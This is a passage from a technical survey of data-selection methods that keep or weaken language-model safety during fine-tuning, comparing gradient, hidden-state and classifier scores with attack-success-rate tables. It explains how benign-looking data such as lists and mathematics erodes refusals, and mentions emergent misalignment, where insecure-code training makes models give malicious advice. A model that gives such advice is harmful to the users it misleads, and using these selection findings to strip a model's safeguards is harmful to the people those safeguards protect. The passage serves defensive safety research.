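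The small dataset also made the models refuse some harmless requests. Adding up to 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones reduced these refusals but lowered the safety rate by about 4 points.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows a limit of model-free scores. They removed the chains of thought from STAR-1 but kept the prompts and final answers. The safety rate fell from 90.3% to 54.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, but rose from 91.4% to 97.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model. The better version of the dataset depended on the model, but a score computed from the data alone is the same for every model. A developer using such a score would therefore have to know in advance which format suits the model.

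### What each method has to run

These methods all choose data without gradients, unlike Pharmacist (2025), which trains a selector for safety examples. They still differ widely in the access they require.

| Method | Used from the model to be trained | Other models | Comparison data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar | Hidden states of a version with no safety training | None | The later task |
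| DPP selection in SPARD | Hidden states | None | The fine-tuning data |
| DataRx | Hidden states and one answer per prompt | None for the score | 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers |
| Refusal cliff | Hidden states during reasoning | None for the score | Examples for training a refusal detector |
| Balanced refusals | Nothing | Two safety classifiers | None |
| STAR-1 | Nothing | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and an embedder | Written safety policies |

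Balanced refusals and STAR-1 are model-free in the loose sense, and a developer can reuse their selections for any model. The developer has to repeat DataRx and refusal-cliff selection for each model, because these methods are meant to find what that model gets wrong. SPARD's selection needs only forward passes, but its safety constraint adds gradient steps during training, and the DPP showed no advantage without those steps.

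The two similarity methods fall in between because they use hidden states only as embeddings. A developer could replace these with embeddings from a separate sentence embedder, which would make the scores loosely model-free. The results might not hold, though, because a chat model's last hidden state may reflect the form of a response as well as its topic. A sentence embedder trained to match meanings might miss relevant similarities in form.

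## How gradient-based selection works

Gradient-based selection estimates how training on an example would change the model's performance on a reference set, whereas DataRx ranks a safety example by how badly the model currently handles its prompt. Developers can use gradient-based selection to choose safety data or to remove general data that weakens safety. Most of the direct tests are of removal.

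### The effect of one training step

Let *θ* stand for the model's parameters and ℓ(*z*; *θ*) for its loss on an example *z*. The gradient *g*(*z*) lists how quickly this loss changes with each parameter. One step of training on a candidate *x* moves the parameters to

*θ*′ = *θ* − *η g*(*x*)

where the learning rate, *η*, sets the size of the step. For a small step, the loss on a reference example *r* changes by roughly the inner product of its gradient and the change in the parameters:

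ℓ(*r*; *θ*′) − ℓ(*r*; *θ*) ≈ *g*(*r*) · (*θ*′ − *θ*) = −*η* *g*(*x*) · *g*(*r*)

The inner product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. If it is positive, training on *x* lowers the loss on *r*. With many reference examples, the developer can average their gradients and take one inner product with the average, which gives the same result as averaging the separate inner products.

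Suppose a model has only two parameters and the reference example is a refusal of a phishing request, with gradient (2, 1). A refusal of a stalking request has gradient (1, 2). The inner product of the two gradients is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so with a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on the stalking refusal lowers the reference loss by about 0.04. A numbered list of party games has gradient (−3, 1), and its inner product with the reference gradient is −5. A step on the list therefore raises the reference loss by about 0.05, making the phishing refusal less likely even though the list's content is harmless.

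If the reference example were a compliant answer to the phishing request, a high score would be a reason to remove the candidate.

Raw inner products also favour examples with large gradients. A third candidate with gradient (10, −8) has an inner product of 12, three times that of the stalking refusal, although its direction matches the reference less well. Cosine similarity removes this advantage, and the stalking refusal then scores 0.80 and the third candidate 0.42. This matters in practice because short responses tend to have large gradients.

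The estimate is reliable only for small steps, since the gradient changes as the parameters move. Suppose the reference loss has a curvature of 10 in every direction. The curvature then adds ½ × 10 × *η*² × ‖*g*(*x*)‖² to the loss after a step. For the stalking refusal and a learning rate of 0.01, this addition is 0.0025, much smaller than the predicted fall of 0.04. With a learning rate of 0.2, the predicted fall is 0.8 and the addition is 1.0, so the loss would rise. Real fine-tuning uses small learning rates but takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the score ignores how the other examples change the model during those steps. The score also predicts the change in reference loss, which may not follow ASR closely.

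### How LESS reduces the cost

Each gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters contains 7 billion numbers, so storing the gradients for 100,000 examples at two bytes per number would take 1.4 million gigabytes. LESS, which Xia, Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2024 for choosing instruction data, reduces the storage needed in two ways.

It first computes gradients only for a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

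LESS then shortens each gradient by random projection, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix of random numbers. This preserves inner products on average. In the two-parameter example, a random projection to one number could add the two entries or subtract the second from the first. Adding gives 3 for both the stalking refusal, (1, 2), and the reference, (2, 1), so the product is 9. Subtracting gives −1 and 1, so the product is −1. The average of 9 and −1 is 4, the true inner product. Either projection alone would be far off, so a practical method uses thousands of them. Keeping 8,192 numbers per example would reduce the storage for 100,000 examples to about 1.6 gigabytes. The developer still has to compute a gradient for every candidate.

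LESS also allows for changes during training. It fine-tunes the adapter briefly on a random part of the data, saves several checkpoints, and adds up the similarities across them, weighted by the learning rate at each one:

*s*(*x*) = Σ *ηₜ* cos(*gₜ*(*x*), *gₜ*(reference set))

Most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient, so the step points in a somewhat different direction from the plain gradient. LESS applies the same rescaling to the candidates' gradients.

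### Harmless examples that break safety

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used a simplified version of LESS to look for harmless data that makes a model less safe. They used keyword matching to remove entries with harmful content or refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, then searched the rest for the 100 examples most likely to make Llama-2-7B-Chat unsafe.

Their reference set has two halves. One contains ten requests about illegal activities with harmful answers, and the other pairs the same ten requests with safe responses. If *g*_harm and *g*_safe are the average gradients of the two halves, the score is

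*s*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) · *g*_harm − *g*(*x*) · *g*_safe

They computed the loss on only the first ten tokens of each response, took gradients only from the model before fine-tuning, and normalised them. They also tested a hidden-state score, which picks the examples whose last hidden state is most similar to that of a harmful example. They then fine-tuned the model on each selection and tested it on 520 harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over five runs.

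| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random 100 | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by hidden states | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 chosen by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Full dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The original model had an ASR of 0%, and training on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8%. Training on 100 harmless-looking examples from Alpaca did as much damage. The full datasets are a less direct comparison, because the model was trained on them for one pass in large batches and on the selected examples for five passes in small batches.

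#### Why the score subtracts safe gradients

Ranking examples by similarity to the harmful gradients alone did not work. On Alpaca, the 100 highest-ranked examples led to an ASR of 46.6% and the 100 lowest-ranked to 53.1%. On Dolly, the highest-ranked led to only 4.9% and the lowest-ranked to 47.9%, the opposite of the intended order. After He and colleagues subtracted the safe gradients, the highest-ranked examples led to much higher ASRs than the lowest-ranked on both datasets (66.5% compared with 3.8% on Alpaca, and 53.3% compared with 17.5% on Dolly).

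A likely reason is that the harmful and safe gradients have a lot in common, since they come from the same requests and both responses are fluent English. Suppose *g*_harm is (3, 1) and *g*_safe is (3, −1), where the first entry is the shared part and only the second distinguishes complying from refusing. A candidate with gradient (2, −1) has an inner product of 5 with *g*_harm, and one with gradient (0.5, 1) has an inner product of 2.5, so the first ranks as more harmful on *g*_harm alone. Their inner products with *g*_safe are 7 and 0.5. Subtracting these removes the shared part and gives final scores of −2 and 2, which reverses the ranking.

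#### Lists and mathematics

Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions. With the gradient score, 45 of the top 100 examples from Alpaca were requests for a list. When the harmful half of the reference set contained hate speech instead, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics questions or unit conversions. With the hidden-state score, all the selected examples were lists.

He et al. then tested the formats directly, searching Alpaca's instructions for phrases such as "Give a list of" and "Calculate" to find lists and mathematics questions. Training on 100 random lists led to an ASR of 39.4%, and training on 100 random mathematics questions led to 56.3%. Rewriting the responses of 100 random examples as lists raised the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%, which is strong evidence that the format itself makes the model less safe. A model trained to start its answers with "1." may also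 do so when the request is harmful.

These results are encouraging for model-free scores. The keyword search uses no neural network, yet the mathematics questions it found raised ASR over random selection by about 80% as much as the gradient score did, and the lists raised it by about half as much. However, the researchers only knew which phrases to search for after seeing what the gradients and hidden states selected.

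Discarding all mathematics examples would also be a poor choice for a developer who wants the model to learn mathematics. The gradient score could separate more damaging mathematics problems from less damaging ones, with little loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems, random selection led to an ASR of 41.0% and an accuracy of 21.0%. Selecting the 100 examples with the lowest gradient scores led to an ASR of 19.4% and an accuracy of 19.2%.

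#### Gradients compared with hidden states

He et al. conclude that gradients are more consistent across datasets than hidden states. Hidden states did slightly better on Alpaca and much worse on Dolly. On GSM8K, hidden states ranked the examples in the wrong order, with the top 100 leading to an ASR of 18.3% and the bottom 100 to 47.3%. *Follow the Gradient* credits gradient selection with a figure of "over 70%", but that figure comes from hidden states on Alpaca.

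The comparison is uneven, though, because only the gradient score used the safe half of the reference set. When both scores used only harmful references, selecting with hidden states led to higher ASRs than selecting with gradients on both Alpaca (71.0% vs. 46.6%) and Dolly (31.8% vs. 4.9%). The advantage of gradients may therefore come partly from subtracting similarity to the safe references. DataRx does a similar subtraction with hidden states, so the subtraction does not require gradients.

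### Learning a weight for every example

The gradient score considers each example separately, but what the model learns depends on the whole training set. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, address this with bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. Every training example *xᵢ* has an adjustable number *ωᵢ*, which determines its weight:

*σᵢ*(*ω*) = exp(*ωᵢ*) / Σ exp(*ωⱼ*)

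The inner problem trains a model on the weighted data. The outer problem chooses the weights so that the resulting model has a low loss on a set of safe examples *sᵢ*:

choose *ω* to minimise Σ ℓ(*θ**(*ω*); *sᵢ*), where *θ**(*ω*) minimises Σ *σᵢ*(*ω*) ℓ(*θ*; *xᵢ*)

Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every change to the examples' weights. SEAL instead trains two copies of the model together, one on both the safe examples and the weighted training data, and the other on only the weighted data. It then compares their losses on each training example. If the loss is 1.4 for the copy that also trains on safe data and 1.1 for the other, training on safe data has made the example harder to fit. The example probably conflicts with the safe data, so SEAL lowers its weight. If the losses are 0.9 and 1.0, SEAL raises the weight. At the end, the developer keeps the highest-ranked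 share of the data and fine-tunes on it normally.

Keeping two copies takes a lot of memory, so the main experiments use a version with only the first copy. This version relies on the assumption that the second copy's loss would be close to zero, because a large model can fit almost any training data. The weight then depends only on the first copy's loss. This could penalise difficult but harmless examples, such as hard mathematics problems, along with unsafe ones.

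Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on a mixture of 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 potentially unsafe examples. Their safe set was another 112,000 ordinary instructions, so it did not consist mainly of refusals. Each method kept 80% of the mixture. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the whole mixture. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won, so 50% means no improvement. Anthropic HH tests helpfulness and harmlessness together.

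| Selection | Llama 3 8B, HH | Llama 3 8B, HEx-PHI | Merlinite 7B, HH | Merlinite 7B, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.8% | 56.3% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| DSIR | 57.6% | 54.0% | 62.3% | 56.4% |
| SEAL | 60.2% | 69.3% | 76.7% | 61.5% |

SEAL clearly outperformed both alternatives here, but the test suited it. A fifth of the mixture was potentially unsafe and each method removed a fifth of the data, so a perfect filter could have removed almost exactly the unsafe part.

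SEAL's advantage over random selection disappeared when Shen and colleagues kept only 20% of the data for Merlinite. Random selection improved the average safety win rate by 15.2 points, while SEAL, using weights learned on two smaller models, improved it by 14.2 to 14.5. Training on less data probably does less damage whatever the data contain. When the fine-tuning data were already harmless, SEAL won 52.6% of comparisons on HEx-PHI and random selection won 53.5%. The evidence for SEAL is therefore strongest when the data contain openly unsafe material, which a content classifier might also find.

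### Bilevel selection of safety data

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, apply the same idea to choosing safety data. Their aim is a model that stays safe when a user later fine-tunes it on data containing some harmful examples. The selector therefore simulates such an attack. If *f* is the loss on 200 safe examples and *h* is the loss on the same prompts with harmful answers, it chooses the weights *w* to minimise

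*f*(*θ**(*w*) − *α* ∇*h*(*θ**(*w*)))

The expression inside *f* is the model after one harmful training step of size *α*. An example gets a high weight if training on it helps the model keep its safe responses after that step. To save computation, the method replaces the full inner training with a single gradient step and treats a second-order term as a constant.

Liu and colleagues selected 5,000 examples from a BeaverTails pool of 11,604 and trained Llama-2-7B on them. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, mostly from GSM8K, of which 0% to 30% were harmful. The table gives averages over five proportions of harmful data. The least-similar method comes from *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*.

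| Safety data | ASR | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 11,604 | 62.1% | 11.6% |
| Random 5,000 | 65.1% | 12.4% |
| Least similar 5,000 | 76.7% | 13.0% |
| Pharmacist 5,000 | 61.6% | 13.8% |

They report gains over training on the full pool of 0.5 points in safety and 2.8 points in accuracy, with safety training 2.46 times faster. The accuracy gain is closer to 2.2 points, because their five accuracies for the full pool average 11.6%, not the 11.0% they print. The speedup also excludes the time spent on selection, which took longer than training on the full pool.

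The safety gain is well within sampling error. At an ASR of about 60%, a test of 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 1.5 points, three times the reported gain. With 10% harmful data, the full pool also led to a lower ASR than Pharmacist on the other two models, by 0.6 points for Gemma-2-9B and 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Pharmacist beat random selection on all three models by 2.7 to 4.0 points, but this advantage is uncertain too, because changing one batch size in the selection procedure moved the ASR between 58.7% and 66.2%.

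The choice of pool had a much larger effect than the choice of examples within it. When the later data contained no harmful examples, the full BeaverTails pool led to an ASR of 57.5%. With the same model and task, another safety dataset, RepNoise-Refusal, led to 2.3%, although it has fewer than half as many examples. Pharmacist improved on random selection by 4.0 points in BeaverTails and 1.2 in RepNoise-Refusal. The DataRx experiments with BeaverTails and Aegis also suggested that the choice of pool matters more.

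### Filtering a dataset of a million examples

The datasets that He and colleagues searched had at most a few tens of thousands of examples. Reddy and colleagues developed SimpleLoRIF to search much larger ones. It simplifies LoRIF, a method for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data.

SimpleLoRIF uses the structure of the gradient. For one layer of the network, the gradient is a large matrix. The method projects it at random to 32 rows and 32 columns, which leaves 1,024 numbers. It then approximates this small matrix by the product of a column *u* and a row *v* with 32 numbers each, so it stores only 64. The similarity of a training example *x* and a reference example *r* is

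*s*(*x*, *r*) = Σ (*uₓ* · *uᵣ*)(*vₓ* · *vᵣ*)

where the sum runs over layers. This equals the inner product of the two approximate gradients. For instance, *u* = (1, 2) and *v* = (3, 1) describe a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), while *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (1, 1) describe one with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying the matching entries and adding them gives 3 + 1 = 4, and the formula gives 1 × 4 = 4 without building either matrix.

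The largest saving comes from computing gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. Reddy and colleagues chose four by testing how well the gradients predicted which mathematics questions a model would start answering correctly after training. They did not repeat this test with safety data.

#### Insecure code and harmful answers

They first applied SimpleLoRIF to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes harmful more broadly. The standard example is a model that learns to write insecure code and then gives malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Insecure code looks much like ordinary code, so this is a hard test for a method that judges examples by their text.

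The candidates were 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matching secure programs. The reference set consisted of harmful answers, unrelated to code, from a model already trained on the insecure programs. The researchers measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure program scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.865 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, but only 0.604 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

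#### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues then filtered Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples that covers conversation, mathematics, code and safety. They grouped 43,469 unsafe reference responses from PKU-SafeRLHF into clusters and compared each candidate with the closest cluster, because a single average over all the references can hide a match. For example, two references with gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0) average to zero, which would give every candidate a score of zero. They removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and named the rest SafeTulu.

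For comparison, they had a language model, Qwen 3 8B, rate every example from 0 to 5 for unsafe content, and removed the 20% rated most unsafe. They also removed 20% using He and colleagues' harmful-minus-safe score. The table gives the ASR under GCG, averaged over three training runs.

| Trained model | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | Language-model judge | Harmful-minus-safe score | SafeTulu |
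|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest ASR with all four models. It also did best under ActorBreaker, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, but improved on the full dataset by only 3 to 7 points. Over-refusal stayed about the same or fell slightly for three models and rose by less than 2 points for Olmo. The headline 22% reduction is relative and refers to Qwen's fall of 10.7 points.

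The gradient filter's advantage over the judge depends partly on how much data each method removes. On Llama 3.2 1B, the judge did best when it removed 10%, with an ASR of 35.0%. The gradient filter reached 33.7% at 10% and its best result, 30.3%, at 20%. The gap is 8.7 points when both methods remove 20%, but 4.7 points when each uses its best setting. Removing 40% raised the ASR above the original level with both methods, probably because it discarded data that helps keep the model safe.

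Even when removing 20% of the data overall, the gradient filter discarded 39.4% of the safety examples from WildJailbreak and 41.0% of those from WildGuardMix, about twice the average rate. One removed example was a brief refusal of a request about illegal pornography. The score has no safe references to subtract, so it may partly reflect the topic of a request. It still worked better than the harmful-minus-safe score, which compared every candidate with two overall averages. Nobody has tested combining clusters with subtraction, which might keep more of the refusals.

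The judge had a similar problem, discarding 32.8% of WildJailbreak and 44.3% of WildGuardMix. The two methods differed more on mathematics, where the judge removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each of three subsets and the gradient filter removed 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4%. In the subset that lost the least to the gradient filter, removed examples were 1.71 times as likely as kept ones to contain a Python error message. Reddy and colleagues suggest that failed code and very direct answers may weaken safety, but they did not test this by retraining a model without these examples.

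All three mathematics subsets lost less than the overall 20%, but He et al. found mathematics more damaging than random examples. The datasets and reference sets differ, so task type alone may be a poor guide to how much damage an example does.

### Two simpler uses of gradients

*GradShield* replaces the reference loss with a safety score, which measures how much more likely the model is to begin its answer to a harmful request with "I", which often starts a refusal, than with "Sure", which often starts a compliant answer. The method takes the inner product of this score's gradient and the gradient of the loss on a training example. Because a training step moves the parameters against the loss gradient, a high inner product means that training on the example would lower the safety score.

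The researchers say they need only one harmful request to compute this. They first fine-tune on all the data and filter it only if the resulting model fails a safety test. To filter, they set a threshold by fitting one or two bell curves to the scores, then adjust it if the next model is still unsafe or has lost too much ability at its task. They report an attack success rate below 6% across their tests, which mixed harmful examples into ordinary tasks. Two curves probably fit such mixtures better than they fit a dataset like Alpaca, which has no separate group of clearly harmful examples.

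*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ranks examples by the length of the gradient, ‖*g*(*x*)‖, and uses no reference set. The theory is that large gradients occur where the training data contradict what the model learned during safety training. In the two-parameter example, this method would discard the candidate with gradient (10, −8), even though training on it would lower the loss on the refusal.

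They chose 3,000 of the roughly 15,000 examples in Dolly by three rules and measured the ASR after fine-tuning:

| Selection | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

In another experiment, with several tasks in sequence, the smallest gradients led to lower ASRs than moderate ones but reduced task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Bach and colleagues recommend moderate gradients as a compromise. They note that the largest gradients come mainly from tasks with short answers, such as classification, where the model would normally write much more. Response length might therefore capture part of this effect without computing gradients, but they did not test that.

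### What the scores depend on

A gradient score belongs to a particular reference set, model and checkpoint, and changing any of these can change the ranking.

He and colleagues show the effect of the reference set most clearly. The top 100 Alpaca examples led to an ASR of 66.5% when selected with references about illegal activities, and 40.2% when selected with hate speech references. In a separate test, using five harmful references instead of ten reduced the ASR from 54.8% to 17.1%. A developer who uses such a score to remove data could therefore miss many damaging examples because a few references were poorly chosen.

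Rankings transfer between models to some extent. He et al. chose examples with Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained other models on them. Compared with random selection, gradient selection raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 53.5 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 33.0 on its 13-billion-parameter version, 17.4 on Llama 3 8B and 14.6 on Gemma 7B. SafeTulu also transferred usefully from the 0.6-billion-parameter model that Reddy et al. used to compute all its gradients.

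The insecure-code experiment gave less reassuring results. The fine-tuned Mistral model still had an AUC of 0.832 when the references were harmful answers from the Qwen model, but the fine-tuned Qwen model's AUC fell to 0.247 when the references came from Mistral. In that case, secure programs outranked insecure ones about three times out of four, so a filter based on these scores would have removed mostly secure programs.

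The checkpoint mattered just as much. Gradient scores computed before training on insecure code had an AUC of 0.431 for the Mistral model and 0.552 for the Qwen model, both close to guessing. The strong result of 0.865 appeared only after the training that the filter is meant to prevent, so it is better evidence that gradients can help explain damage afterwards than that they can predict it. A developer screening new data could first run a short fine-tune on a sample, as LESS does, and compute the scores from that checkpoint. It is not known whether a short run would bring out the signal in insecure code.

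## Gradient-free and gradient-based selection compared on the same data

Researchers have to run both kinds of method on the same pool to find out whether gradients select better data than a score that takes less compute. Five studies do this, and each also introduces its own method.

### Word counts against gradients

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* compares DSIR, which uses no neural network, with LESS and SEAL, which use gradients. The data pool contains 25,000 patient questions from an online doctors' forum. A language model had rewritten 20,000 of the answers to make them safer, and the other 5,000 were original answers with high harm ratings. In one of the forum's worst-rated answers, a doctor told a patient with a swollen neck after root canal treatment that they did not need to postpone a flight.

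Each method kept 80% of the pool, so a perfect filter could have removed exactly the 5,000 harmful answers. The reference set was another 25,000 answers that clinicians had reviewed. The safe rate in the table is the share of 466 patient questions that the trained model answered safely, as judged by GPT-4. The health score measures how well open-ended medical answers meet criteria written by doctors.

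| Selection | Llama 3.1 8B, safe rate | Llama 3.1 8B, health score | Qwen 3 8B, safe rate | Qwen 3 8B, health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 57.3% | 15.1% | 79.8% | 30.8% |
| Random | 62.9% | 14.6% | 81.8% | 31.2% |
| DSIR | 62.7% | 17.0% | 81.3% | 32.4% |
| LESS | 63.1% | 16.5% | 82.0% | 31.3% |
| SEAL | 64.7% | 18.9% | 82.6% | 31.3% |
| S-BDS | 69.3% | 19.0% | 85.6% | 31.8% |

Models trained on data selected by DSIR or LESS were about as safe as those trained on randomly selected data. On 466 questions, DSIR produced one fewer safe answer than random selection with Llama and two fewer with Qwen, while LESS produced one more with both. SEAL produced eight more with Llama and four more with Qwen. Each result comes from a single training run, and a safe rate near 63% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so even SEAL's lead could be due to chance.

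The random row also suggests how noisy the results are. Randomly dropping a fifth of the pool leaves the share of harmful answers unchanged, yet it raised Llama's safe rate by 5.6 points, far more than DSIR, LESS or SEAL gained over random selection. The difference may be luck, or the shorter training may have helped, since every run made three passes over its data and a smaller dataset therefore meant fewer training steps.

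DSIR's failure is still surprising. A language model wrote the safe answers in this pool and human doctors wrote the harmful ones, so the two sets use different words, which should help DSIR tell them apart. Its tendency to select short texts may have hidden this difference. Its selection did lead to better health scores than random selection on both models, and to the best health score of all on Qwen.

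S-BDS, the study's own method, adds a term to SEAL that stops the learned weights from concentrating on a few examples. When the researchers ran SEAL on the mixture from its original paper, the top 5% of examples received 42% of the total weight. Most other weights were close to zero, so their order meant little, but SEAL uses that order to decide which fifth of the examples to drop. The extra term reduced the top 5%'s share to 13%. S-BDS was 30 answers ahead of random selection on Llama and 18 ahead on Qwen, which is harder to attribute to chance.

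The proportion of safety data had a larger effect than any of these selections. In a second experiment, the researchers combined the reviewed and selected answers into one safety-oriented set and mixed it with 50,000 unscreened answers from the forum. Moving from only unscreened data to only safety-oriented data raised Llama's safe rate from 38.0% to 74.7% and Qwen's from 69.7% to 86.3%. Both models had their best health scores with an equal mixture of the two.

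#### A rival's test of DSIR and SEAL

In the original SEAL experiments, SEAL beat DSIR on both safety tests with both models. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison while developing a different method and got more mixed results. They tested Llama 3 8B, one of the two original models, and three others. They used the same mixture of ordinary instructions and harmful examples, but each method discarded 10% of it instead of 20%. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, judged by GPT-4o, that each model won against a model trained on the full mixture. HH and HEx-PHI measure safety, and SlimOrca measures general usefulness.

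| Model | DSIR, HH | SEAL, HH | DSIR, HEx-PHI | SEAL, HEx-PHI | DSIR, SlimOrca | SEAL, SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.4 | 58.2 | 60.8 | 68.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 63.7 | 58.6 | 57.0 | 50.3 | 52.0 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.0 | 56.9 | 66.1 | 60.4 | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2 | 58.9 | 52.6 | 51.4 | 48.8 | 50.8 |

DSIR did better than SEAL in seven of the eight safety comparisons, and SEAL did better in all four usefulness comparisons. The two smallest models were fine-tuned on the data selected for Llama 3 8B. This did not affect DSIR, whose weights do not depend on the model, but it may have put SEAL at a disadvantage.

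This pool also suits a method that counts words, as DSIR does, because its harmful and ordinary examples differ in style as well as in safety. The harmful examples come from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations and the ordinary ones from SlimOrca. DSIR's reference set consisted of ordinary instructions, so DSIR could discard many harmful examples just because they didn't read like SlimOrca. A developer whose harmful and harmless data come from the same source can't rely on that difference in style.

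The study doesn't show how these methods compare with selecting examples at random, because its random baseline discards individual tokens, not whole examples. Compared with that baseline, DSIR scored 15 points higher on HH with Llama 3 8B but 4 points lower on HEx-PHI.

#### Removing tokens instead of examples

The method that Li and colleagues were developing, TOSS, fine-tunes two copies of the model, one on harmful data and one on useful data. It then scores each token of a response by how much better the harmful copy predicts it:

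score = loss under the useful copy − loss under the harmful copy

If the useful copy gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the harmful copy gives it 0.5, the losses are 3.0 and 0.7, so the token's score is the difference, 2.3. TOSS leaves the highest-scoring 10% of tokens out of the training loss and keeps the rest of each response.

With Llama 3 8B, TOSS won 88.8% of comparisons on HH and 87.5% on HEx-PHI, far more than DSIR or SEAL. But the harmful copy had been trained on Anthropic red-teaming data, the same kind of data that made the pool unsafe. With a pool of harmless-looking data, including examples that He and colleagues had found to damage safety, TOSS's advantage over SEAL on HEx-PHI nearly disappeared: TOSS won 55.8% of comparisons and SEAL won 55.6%.

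### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is the most obvious external model for finding dangerous training data. The June 2026 paper *DataShield* argues that such classifiers miss harmless-looking examples that degrade safety, but they perform better in its own results than this claim suggests, at least at the top of the ranking.

The researchers had Llama Guard 3 estimate how likely each example in Alpaca and Dolly was to be unsafe. They fine-tuned three chat models on the 1,000 examples with the highest estimates and, separately, on the 1,000 with the lowest. They repeated this using He and colleagues' harmful-minus-safe gradient score to rank the examples. A good ranking should produce a high ASR from the riskiest examples and a low one from the safest. The table gives the ASR averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

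| Model and data | Random 1,000 | Llama Guard, riskiest | Llama Guard, safest | Gradients, riskiest | Gradients, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 21.6% | 29.6% | 12.4% | 35.1% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 15.1% | 25.3% | 11.3% | 18.8% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Alpaca | 14.9% | 30.1% | 16.9% | 20.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 22.2% | 79.5% | 55.2% | 81.2% | 44.4% |
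| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 13.2% | 36.4% | 42.2% | 67.8% | 23.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Dolly | 15.5% | 79.2% | 37.3% | 69.0% | 35.7% |

In three of the six settings, the examples that Llama Guard rated riskiest did more damage than those the gradient score rated riskiest. Dolly contains some requests that a classifier can recognise as improper, such as how to fake a fever to trick a parent, and training on these may account for much of the effect.

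The classifier was much worse at identifying safe data. On Dolly, the 1,000 examples it rated safest led to a higher ASR than a random 1,000 for all three models. For Llama 3.1, they did more damage than the examples the classifier rated riskiest. A low estimate from Llama Guard means the text contains nothing harmful, but such text causes much of the damage. The gradient score had the same weakness on Dolly to a lesser degree.

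Reward models are another kind of external scorer. Liang and colleagues tested one as a predictor of accuracy, but the main comparisons in these five studies don't include any, so those comparisons can't show how reward models compare with gradients for safety.

### Reading hidden states at one layer

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, rank examples by the model's hidden states, as He and colleagues did in their simpler test, but choose the layer more carefully. (This is a different group from the developers of TOSS.) Their method, LARF, first looks for the layer that has the most influence on refusals. It makes all the weights in one layer 10% or 20% larger, then the same amount smaller, and counts how many harmless but alarming requests the model refuses each time. If *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ are the two counts and *α* is the size of the change, the layer's sensitivity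 is

*k* = (*c*⁺ − *c*⁻) / *α*

using whichever of the two sizes gives the larger value. The most sensitive layer was the 13th in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and the 18th in Qwen 2.5. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on the riskiest examples according to each layer from the 11th to the 31st, and the 13th led to the highest ASR.

LARF then scores each training example much as DataRx does, by comparing its hidden state with the average for refusals and the average for compliant answers. LARF uses only the chosen layer and reverses the sign, so a high score is a reason to remove the example. When the researchers dropped the comparison with refusals, the riskiest and safest examples became harder to tell apart, which matches what He and colleagues found with gradients.

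The main test again fine-tunes each model on the 1,000 riskiest examples, so a higher ASR means better detection. GradSafe, one of the baselines, was designed to detect jailbreak prompts. It replaces every response with "Sure" before computing gradients, so it ignores the response the model will train on. The table gives the average over the same three sets of requests.

| Model and data | Random | SEAL | GradSafe | Harmful-minus-safe gradients | LARF |
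|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 15.5% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 36.2% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 16.7% | 15.9% | 5.3% | 8.9% | 40.0% |
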